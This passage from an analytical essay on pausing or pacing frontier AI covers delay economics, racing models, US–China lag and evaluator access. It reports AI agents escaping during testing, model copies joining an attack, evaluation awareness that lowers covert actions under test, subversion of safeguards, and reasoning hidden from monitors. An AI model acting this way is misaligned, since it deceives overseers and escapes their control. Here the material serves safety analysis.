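Amodei and Bostrom disagree less than this suggests. Both want the delay to come near the critical level of capability, and Amodei thinks the industry is getting close to it. But waiting until the last moment is risky. Developers might miss that moment, which may pass quickly if AI is doing much of the research. The finished system might also escape while they study it, as OpenAI's agents did during testing in the summer of 2026.

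### What a year of delay costs

Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75 per cent of the people now alive. If advanced AI could prevent these deaths, delaying it would mean that many more people die. On ChinaTalk, Lambert and his co-hosts discuss how an 18-month pause would set back cancer cures.

A simple calculation shows how much safety a delay must buy to be worth that price. Assume that successful AI would immediately prevent all deaths, that failure would kill everyone, and that only people now alive count. Assume too that waiting a year postpones the whole benefit by a year and that nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime. Let *p* be the probability of extinction if developers launch the system now, and *q* the probability if they launch it a year later. Launching now saves a share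 1 − *p* of the people alive today, on average. Launching in a year saves 0.9925(1 − *q*), because 0.75 per cent have died by then. Delay is better if

*p* − *q* > 0.0075(1 − *p*), approximately.

| Extinction risk if launched now | Risk after a year must be below | Share of the risk to remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25% | About 75% |
| 10% | 9.3% | About 7% |
| 20% | 19.4% | About 3% |
| 50% | 49.6% | Less than 1% |

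The answer depends heavily on the initial risk. On these assumptions, a year's delay is not worthwhile if that risk is below about 0.75 per cent, even if the delay would remove it entirely. If the risk is more than 10 per cent, as Evan Hubinger estimates, the delay is worthwhile as long as a year of work would remove about a fifteenth of it.

The assumption that AI would prevent all deaths strongly favours the case against delay. If AI prevented only one death in ten, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of 0.075 per cent of people now alive, and a 10 per cent risk would have to fall only to 9.93 per cent to offset those deaths. Delay also wouldn't postpone all the benefits. As 80,000 Hours points out, people could keep using existing models, which might already transform medicine, while companies stopped building more powerful ones. The only deaths due to the delay would therefore be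 those that more powerful models would have prevented and existing ones could not.

Counting future people means that a much smaller cut in extinction risk would justify a year's delay, because extinction would prevent all their lives, while the delay would hardly affect them. If a thousand people will live in the future for every person alive now, and each counts equally, the required cut falls about a thousandfold, to less than one in 100,000.

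### How Jones and Bostrom weigh the risk

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for what AI could bring. In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the answer depends on how much people value extra consumption as they get richer. He represents this with a number, γ (gamma), in the utility function

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

where *c* is consumption and *ū* is a constant that makes life better than death. When γ is 1, the formula becomes *ū* + log *c*, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing has a ceiling, so even infinite wealth adds only a limited amount.

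Jones first supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction. From American data, he takes a year of life to be worth about six times a year's consumption. A 1 per cent risk is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain, so society should go ahead. As people get richer, they value their lives more highly, and society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

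With γ at 1, society should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is one in three. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57 per cent and the total risk is 4 per cent. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, society should not start at all.

He then treats extinction as a one-time risk when society adopts AI, and calculates the highest risk worth taking. He also allows for the possibility that AI halves the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

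| What AI brings | γ near 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, death rate unchanged | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth, death rate halved | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption, death rate unchanged | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption, death rate halved | 95% | 30% | 27% |

In the cases where the wellbeing people get from consumption has a ceiling, getting richer justifies little risk of extinction, but living longer can justify a lot. The ceiling doesn't limit the risk people will take to live longer, because they are weighing one effect on their survival against another.

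With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, placing more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI leaves the death rate unchanged. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 per cent, because every later generation also lives longer. This is compatible with the break-even calculation, in which counting future people strengthens the case for delay. Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, which would deprive all future generations of the benefit, whereas a year's delay would deprive them of almost nothing.

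Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI while safety work can still lower the risk, and to apply his cutoffs only afterwards, so a cutoff of 29 per cent is not an argument against waiting. He also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and they would choose lower cutoffs.

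Houlden's "The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk" (2024) extended Jones's analysis to include pauses. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind his results on how long to pause. With the corrected code, pausing is the best choice in certain cases.

Bostrom begins with the same choice between now and never, but reaches a much higher cutoff. He assumes people would live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is how long they would live if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. On those assumptions, launching superintelligence increases life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33 per cent.

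When the launch date can vary, Bostrom finds that launching at once is best in most cases if the initial risk is low. At higher risks it is usually best to wait, typically for less than ten years. The longest delays come when safety research is fairly slow, because fast research soon makes the risk acceptable, while waiting achieves little if research is very slow. When the risk is extreme and safety work does nothing to reduce it, the best choice is never to launch.

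One of Bostrom's simplifications overstates the harm of delay. To give people 40 more years on average, he assumes that they die at a constant rate of one in 40, or 2.5 per cent, a year. Among people alive now, the actual rate is about 0.75 per cent and rises as they age. The first year of waiting would therefore involve less than a third of the deaths he assumes.

The assumed death rate can greatly change how long a delay is justified. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and each year of safety work removes a fifth of what remains. The break-even rule justifies waiting three years at a death rate of 2.5 per cent, which brings the risk down to about 10 per cent. At a death rate of 0.75 per cent, it justifies waiting eight years, which brings the risk down to just over 3 per cent. The true figure would be somewhat lower than eight years because people now alive will grow older. Bostrom's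 case for short delays is therefore weaker than it looks, at least when safety work progresses steadily.

In Bostrom's most elaborate version, developers don't know how dangerous their system is and learn from tests. The chance that the system fails a test equals the chance that it would cause a catastrophe. The best policy is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, with no fixed date. A system that recognises tests could pass more often than it should, which would make this policy less safe. Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if decision-makers act on the results. OpenAI released Astra after its testers could not say whether it was safe, which is a bad sign both for the reliability of tests and for whether decision-makers will act on them.

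The best launch date also differs from person to person. Bostrom expects people who are old, ill or poor to favour an earlier launch, since they have less to lose by gambling and less time to wait. Jones likewise finds that poorer people should accept more risk for higher living standards. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that people who care only about their own survival should accept bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity. A company head or a president might reasonably prefer a date that is too early for everyone else.

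In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people now alive, although he has argued earlier that very long delays can be justified when future generations count. In a note on the paper, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says a full judgement would have to consider other important factors.

### Whether a later jump would cancel the gain

Opponents of a pause argue that it would create an "overhang", a stockpile of chips and better methods that companies would use all at once when the pause ended.

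Suppose more chips and better methods let a company triple the effective computing power of its largest training run each year. Over the next three years it would normally train models at 3, 9 and 27 times today's level. Now suppose a two-year pause stops the first two runs, but the company keeps buying chips and improving its methods. In the third year it can go straight to 27 times today's level. The most powerful model arrives on the same date as it would have without the pause, and researchers have lost the chance to study the two smaller ones.

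If the pause also froze chips and methods, the company would start again at 3, and the world would gain two years. If growth continued at half its usual rate (measured in doublings), the first new run would be at 9, a gain of one year. In general, the time gained is the length of the pause multiplied by the share of growth it stops.

That share is probably well above zero for a long and complete pause. Researchers have to try many methods on large models to find out whether they work, and companies buy chips partly because they expect new models to earn money. The share is likely to be smaller for a narrow pause. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, it moved most of the freed computing power to other models within a week, so its researchers could keep developing methods.

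Rules can also reduce the stockpile directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* Bostrom discusses, want a global ban on advanced AI systems, the computing infrastructure for them, and research into better algorithms. That would largely prevent an overhang but would require far more intrusive enforcement. NDTV Profit reports that Amodei thinks companies could evade limits on computing power more easily than checks on a model's behaviour.

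He prefers safety checkpoints. The company in the example could not jump straight to 27 if it had to meet the requirements for 3 and 9 first. The checkpoints would have to stay in force after the pause, when companies would have the most unused computing power and the strongest reason to catch up.

The pause would still have some value even if AI development caught up completely afterward, because researchers would have had two more years to study existing models and companies two more years to secure their systems. Whether that is worth losing the intermediate models depends on how much researchers can learn from today's models.

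### The case for stopping altogether

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that pacing is far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and writes, "You need to stop the car!" In September he took Amodei to be proposing to slow down to about 50, but he changed the figure to 85 after the November essay.

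He also estimates how much time Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would buy. If there are six model generations between self-improving AI and the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it, the waits add up to 84 days. He calls this estimate optimistic because it assumes no progress or overhang during the waits, and because six generations may be too many. On the same assumptions, the 60- to 90-day waits Amodei wants from legislation would add 12 to 18 months. That comes close to the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for, but the 84 days from Anthropic's own experiment do not.

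The comparison with fog is persuasive to the extent that developers can't see the edge. A driver who can see a short way ahead is safer at a lower speed, because the car can stop in time. Tests and monitoring are meant to give developers that view, but tests become less reliable as models get better at recognising them, which strengthens the case for stopping rather than slowing down.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the size of the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence soon. Suppose that a quarter of the people now alive would die during a 30-year halt. If the halt reduced the risk of extinction from 95 to 20 per cent, their average chance of living to benefit from successful AI would rise from 5 to 60 per cent. If it reduced the risk from 10 to 1 per cent, that chance would fall from 90 to about 74 per cent. Someone who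 cares only about people now alive should therefore favour a long halt in the first case and oppose it in the second.

People who count future generations would often support a halt at much lower risks. Bostrom replies that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone now alive will die anyway. He compares humanity to a heart patient who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation and will die without it. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. The comparison also leaves out that human extinction, unlike a patient's death in surgery, would prevent the birth of everyone who would have lived later.

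The best-known call for a halt, the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025, would bar developers from going ahead without scientific consensus and public support. Under Amodei's plan, development continues unless a model fails a check. So when the evidence is unclear, his plan would probably allow work that the statement would forbid. According to 80,000 Hours, two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but they don't necessarily want a ban.

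The Institute's condition could be very hard to meet. If scientists can't reliably judge how dangerous a model is, as Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield argue against Amodei's plan, then scientists are unlikely to agree that superintelligence is safe. A temporary prohibition might then last for decades. Supporters who think the risk is very high would accept that, and so might those who give great weight to future generations. But someone who puts the risk at a few per cent and cares mainly about people now alive would expect a halt that long to lead to more deaths than it prevented.

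## Why companies do not slow down alone

A company head convinced that the whole industry should slow down may still have good reason not to go first. Customers, researchers and investors can move to a rival, and if the rival is less careful, the danger may hardly change.

### A race between two companies

Suppose companies A and B each choose between slowing down and racing. To use illustrative numbers, if both move at the same speed, each earns 10. If only one races, it earns 14 and the other earns 4. Racing also makes an accident more likely, and an accident would hurt both companies through lawsuits, lost customers or harsh new laws. Each company that races therefore costs A and B 3 each.

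| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 1, B gets 11 |
| **A races** | A gets 11, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Both companies would rather slow down together (a payoff of 10 each) than both race (4 each). But if B slows, A gets 11 by racing and 10 by slowing. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 1 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

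A large enough shared danger changes the result. If each company that raced did more than 6 in harm to both companies, each would slow down whatever the other did. If the harm were between 4 and 6, A would slow down if it expected B to, and race otherwise, so a promise that A could check would be enough. These figures include only harm to the companies. An accident could harm the public far more, so companies may race even when the total danger is enormous.

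A penalty of more than 1 also stops A from racing if A trusts B to slow down, and a penalty of more than 3 stops A whatever B does. This assumes that every breach is detected. If outsiders caught only one breach in four, the penalties would have to be four times as large.

Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can punish a broken truce without an outside enforcer. Suppose two companies choose every year whether to race or slow down, and each will race forever once the other has raced. A company that breaks the truce gains 1 that year and loses 6 in every later year. Keeping the truce is in a company's interest as long as each year has at least a one in seven chance of being followed by another. But the threat works only if the rival notices the breach and there is a later year in which to retaliate. A company that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead, through recursive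 self-improvement, has little to fear from retaliation next year.

OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted parts of their work in 2026 without an agreement. Those halts were short or narrow, so neither company lost much ground to competitors, and OpenAI had just had an accident of its own. The payoff table shows why a company is much less likely to slow down alone when the slowdown is long and would put it far behind.

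### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the danger

In the payoff table, a company either races or slows down. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), it chooses how much safety to give up. Each of *n* teams has a random level of capability *c*, between 0 and *μ*, and picks a level of safety *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds powerful AI first. Its AI works with probability *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster and everyone gets 0. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

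If all teams know one another's capabilities, the runner-up's incentive to overtake limits how safe the leader can be. To overtake a leader with safety *s* and a capability advantage of Δ, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between teams. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if *s* is above Δ/*e*. A leader with an advantage of 0.3 can keep its safety as high as 0.6 without being overtaken if enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 if enmity is 1.

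If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Adding teams lowers this level because a team is harmed by its own carelessness only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win against more rivals.

When *μ* is 2, the largest possible gap in capability counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution. The paper's formulas then give the following risks of disaster.

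| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams can tell when a gamble could succeed. Ignorance is never riskier than knowledge, but full knowledge is sometimes safer than partial knowledge. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* at 1, the risk is 56 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if both teams know both capabilities.

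These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with one winner and teams that cannot negotiate. It still suggests that companies should share safety methods and accident reports freely but be more careful with news of their progress. OpenAI's plan to publish its models' perplexity could help rivals agree on a limit, but a company could also learn from the figures exactly how close it is to overtaking. Armstrong and colleagues note, however, that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder to build. As a compromise, companies could show their capability figures to an evaluator who tells rivals only whether each company has kept within the limit.

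### The race to the top

Amodei accepts that competition can make companies less careful, but he thinks one company can use competition to make others more careful. In his "Race to the Top", a company adopts a responsible practice and attracts people who value it, which pressures rivals to follow. The company also publishes its safety research for others to use.

His main example is recruitment. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. In the payoff table, this amounts to a bonus for the company that slows down. A bonus of more than 1 would keep A from racing while B slows, but A would slow down while B raced only if the bonus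 exceeded 3.

OpenAI quickly promised to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators, but this is only weak evidence that rivals would copy a long delay, because admitting evaluators slows a company down very little. Competition led Anthropic to drop its own pledge to pause.

thezvi, the pen name of Zvi Mowshowitz, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that its example encourages others to do both. He thinks even the best practices in the industry are woefully inadequate, so spreading them isn't worth the extra speed. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of how much it matters to recruits.

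Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, though he writes that it also gives a company more influence over its rivals. He adds that a company can still exert some influence from behind, which thezvi takes as a reason not to race for the lead. According to *Racing to the Precipice*, another strong competitor usually raises the danger. Anthropic's existence therefore makes the world safer only if its influence on other companies outweighs that added danger. Amodei believes it does, but the evidence he offers is mostly his own experience.

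### Four ways to pause together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed an early scheme for a joint pause in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work too, while researchers study the danger and design safeguards. Everyone resumes once the safeguards meet agreed standards.

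Under this scheme, a company that finds a danger doesn't lose ground by admitting it. In August 2026, by contrast, OpenAI restricted its work on Astra while its rivals were free to continue. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions:

- *Voluntary pausing.* Each developer decides for itself, and public pressure is the only penalty.
- *A pausing agreement.* Developers promise one another in advance to pause under certain conditions.
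- *A shared auditor.* Several developers have the same auditor test their models, and all of them agree to pause if any model fails.
- *A legal requirement.* The law obliges developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

Voluntary pausing does little to solve the prisoner's dilemma, because critics can't punish a breach they never hear about. An agreement between companies can add penalties, and a shared auditor makes breaches easier to detect. Both raise competition law questions, which Alaga and Schuett identified as a serious obstacle three years before Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver. Both also cover only the companies that sign. A law could bind every developer in a country, but not those abroad.

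A shared pause also tempts companies to influence the test results that trigger it. A company about to overtake the leader has a reason to dispute the leader's failed test, while a company far behind may welcome any failure that stops the others. The auditor would need tests that neither company could easily influence.

### Developers outside an agreement

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI could each undo much of what OpenAI and Anthropic agreed. Hassabis and Musk praised Amodei's essay in September but did not promise to slow down. Meta's Alexandr Wang has since become more outspoken. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that on 22 November he warned against handing society over to AI and urged researchers to leave the "default path". But his essay does not commit Meta to a slower schedule.

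A partial agreement could still help. In *Racing to the Precipice*, with *μ* at 2, enmity at 1 and all capabilities known, cutting the field from five teams to three lowers the risk of disaster from 67 to 53 per cent. This is roughly what would happen if three of the five companies joined forces and two stayed out. Most of the danger would remain, which is why both Amodei and thezvi want legislation. Even a law might do little if companies can comply without reducing the risk. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game if they chose to, and he thinks the other three companies could game it too.

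Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, alter and run them. A developer that later joined an agreement could not recall the models it had already released. Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can monitor what they do on their own computers.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how soon hackers might get open-weight models as skilled as today's best closed ones. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks, including a 32-step break-in to a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months.

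AISI found that safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused a few tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying. The institute cautions that open-weight developers may take longer to match the unusually large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

### How far behind China is

Most leading Chinese companies release open-weight models, so estimates of how far open-weight models lag overlap with estimates of how far Chinese models lag. The research institute Epoch AI compares countries on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests individual Chinese models. More recent estimates come from ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* and from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, published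 in late November.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models on hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| ChinaTalk | Chinese and US models | 6 to 7 months |
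| Tom's Hardware | Chinese and Western models, November 2026 | 6 to 7 months, perhaps rising to 9 |

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier vary partly because of the method. Epoch AI puts the lag at four months and also at 8 points on its index. But it calculates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months.

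The choice of test matters even more. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of text models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. But The Decoder reported that when AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, they found it well behind the leading US models at offensive hacking.

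In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on another index and the best American model 65, a gap of 28 per cent. Neither percentage shows how long China would need to catch up, because gaining a few points can take a week on one test and a year on another. The best current estimate is that China trails by six to nine months in general capability and by less in some specific skills.

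### How much delay the lead allows

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks as concluding from a US lead of six to nine months that "every month counts". Amodei instead concludes from a similar lead that US companies can slow down, but only by the length of that lead.

A simple calculation shows what this limit means. Measure progress in months of normal American development, and let *L* be the US lead. Let *f* be the speed of US development after it slows down and *g* the speed of Chinese development, both as fractions of the normal American speed. The lead then lasts

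*L*/(*g* − *f*) months,

provided that *g* is greater than *f*. By the end, the US has delayed its own progress by *L*(1 − *f*)/(*g* − *f*) months.

If China continues at full speed (*g* = 1), the US can delay by at most the length of its lead before China catches up. With a seven-month lead, it could stop completely for seven months or work at half speed for 14. Either would be a seven-month delay, and the delay would have to be shorter if the US wanted to keep some of its lead. Anthropic's six-week delay is well within this limit, but the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for exceeds it.

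If American companies slow down, Chinese development may well slow down too, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American developers closely. Some use distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Chinese developers also adopt methods that US companies have already tested, buy similar training environments, and get ideas through blog posts, conversations and theft.

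The US could slow down for much longer without losing its lead if Chinese development slowed too. Suppose Chinese development fell to three quarters of the normal American speed while the US worked at half speed. A seven-month lead would then last 28 months and allow the US to delay its development by 14 months. If China slowed down as much as the US, the lead would never run out. Nobody knows how fast Chinese development would be during an American slowdown, and it could speed up if Chinese companies learned to do more on their own.

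ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or on AI-run research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Each step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power that the last one took, so giving up a large share of computing power would set the US back less than one might expect. Delaying releases might preserve the whole lead, because Chinese developers would have to wait longer for new models to copy. But delaying releases alone would not necessarily slow the development of the most advanced models.

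A larger lead over China might not persuade American policymakers to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. None had a clear answer, and the policies she examined implied that a bigger lead is always better. Some people would widen the lead by speeding up American AI through recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei wants to limit. His argument would be easier to test if he named the smallest lead he could accept. thezvi thinks the US has more room to slow down than Amodei allows, because China might not push the frontier much further if it caught up.

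### Export controls

The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China but licenses some, including Nvidia's H200. Amodei wants tighter controls to widen the US lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that of the factors within US control that could let China close the gap, access to chips and chipmaking tools is the most important.

Chinese executives have supported the claim that chips are the bottleneck. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that the ban on chip shipments was his company's problem and that money never had been. According to 80,000 Hours, the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China.

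The chip controls have leaked. Feith (2026) told the Senate in June that reports of smuggling and loopholes pointed to a very large flow of advanced American technology. Chinese companies have also rented chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The US has since tightened its rules on rentals, and Tom's Hardware relays a report that the maker of the GLM models delayed releases as a result. The same article describes better defences against distillation at American companies, so if the gap is now growing, chip controls may not be the only reason.

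The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* opposes US chip export controls and the view behind them that whoever builds AGI first wins everything. The controls encourage China to become self-sufficient. DeepSeek is already moving its software to Huawei's chips, and each company that switches reduces the US's future leverage.

*Racing to the Precipice* models the leader's safety, when capabilities are known, as Δ/*e*, its lead divided by enmity. Export controls increase the lead, which makes the leader safer, but they may also increase enmity. If the lead rose from 0.3 to 0.4 while enmity rose from 0.6 to 1, safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. Controls also do nothing for safety if US companies use the extra lead to go faster. The case for controls as a safety measure therefore depends on a commitment to slow down, which the current controls do not require.

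### What the US and China could verify

After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments. Neither quoted statement limits what a developer may build.

Even the incident channel needs more work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. He suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, thinks the limited results of September may be close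 to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi went further in November and agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The agreement would also be very difficult to check, since neither army is likely to let the other watch how it makes decisions.

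Some limits on AI development would be easier to verify than others. Large training runs need many advanced chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors would have fairly few sites to watch. Outsiders can also test any open-weight model, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3, but they cannot learn from a released model what its developer is using internally. To verify a limit on AI-run research, inspectors would need access to staff records and code, and each government would suspect the other's inspectors of stealing secrets. Better training methods would make verification harder because developers could do more with fewer chips.

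The country in the lead can accept imperfect verification. Suppose the US works at half speed under an agreement while China secretly continues at the full American speed. If the US discovers this after six months, its lead has shrunk by three months, to about four. China has no lead to draw on and would fall further behind for as long as US cheating stayed hidden, so it would probably need stricter inspections than the US before it could safely agree.

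## What evaluators can learn at each level of access

How much an evaluator can find out depends on what the developer lets it see. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed that six people from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, would work inside the company for four months. They will look for subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions, for example by weakening the safeguards on itself or on its successors. OpenAI's announcement, which thezvi quotes, lists four claims for Apollo to assess:

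1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

A single clear counterexample would disprove any of these claims. Supporting a claim is harder, because the evaluator must have looked where a counterexample would be. In the table, white-box access means access to a model's internal workings, and a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

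| Claim | What could disprove it | What an evaluator needs to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | One training run that rewarded it | Training data, rewards and checkpoints from every important run |
| Strong tests do not elicit it | One successful test, perhaps using ordinary queries | Versions without safeguards, fine-tuning, raw reasoning and white-box access |
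| No attempts in internal use | One log or one employee's account | Nearly complete records of internal use, and staff who can explain them |
| The reasoning would be detectable | One attempt that left no trace in the reasoning | Raw reasoning, white-box access and access to the monitoring system |

### Querying the model and changing it

With black-box access, an evaluator gives the model prompts or tasks and sees only its outputs. That is enough to prove that a model can do something, such as break into a test network. But if the model fails, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacked the skill, ran into a safeguard or held back.

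Tests before release also cover only the situations that the testers thought of. A summary in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, dated 9 July 2026, says that Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found no evidence that it posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. That same week, copies of Sol made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo's finding may still be right, since it was a comparison with other models, but such a comparison could hardly show what hundreds of agents would do once they found a way to talk to one another.

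Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block them. An evaluator who wants to know the worst that could happen if these safeguards fail needs a version without them. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of Sol for its tests in June 2026. Testing such a version may also reveal tendencies that safety training has suppressed but not removed. It can't show how well the safeguards work, though. For that, an evaluator has to test the ordinary version and confirm that customers get the same one.

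Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further. Suppose a model does badly on a hacking test, but does very well after an evaluator trains it on a few dozen similar problems. It probably had most of the skill already and wasn't using it. But the extra training may have taught the model what the evaluator was looking for. Fine-tuning strengthens the tests behind Apollo's second claim, but a model that misbehaves only after fine-tuning might never do so in ordinary use.

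### Reading the model's reasoning

A model's raw chain of thought can show whether the model broke a rule by accident or on purpose. It can also reveal evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves.

In Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), the clearest evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour comes from an experiment on o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025. Researchers edited o3's reasoning as it worked. When they removed the passages in which it considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Because the researchers made the changes themselves, the results show that reasoning about a possible test affected o3's behaviour and did not merely accompany it. An outsider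 with only ordinary black-box access could not have run the experiment, because that access doesn't let an evaluator edit a model's reasoning.

A simple calculation shows how much evaluation awareness can weaken a good test result. Take the extreme case of a model that never attempts subversion when it recognises a test, and suppose it goes through 3,000 tests without one attempt. By a standard statistical rule, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of attempts in such tests is below 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. If the model recognised a share *a* of the tests, its rate when it believes a task is real could be as high as

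0.1/(1 − *a*) per cent.

The limit is 0.2 per cent if the model recognised half the tests, about the share researchers found for Astra, and 10 per cent if it recognised 99 per cent of them. Over a million real tasks inside the company, that means at most 2,000 attempts in the first case and at most 100,000 in the second. Running more tests of the same kind would lower the limit only slowly. The evaluator would do better to find tests the model can't recognise, or to look for signs that it recognised a test without writing this down.

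Apollo's fourth claim depends on whether a model would have to write down its reasons for subversion. Anthropic claimed in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but thought that Opus 4 could in theory act on a misaligned goal "instinctively", without spelling it out. METR considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited. That reassurance is weaker for the much more capable models of late 2026.

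### Looking inside the model

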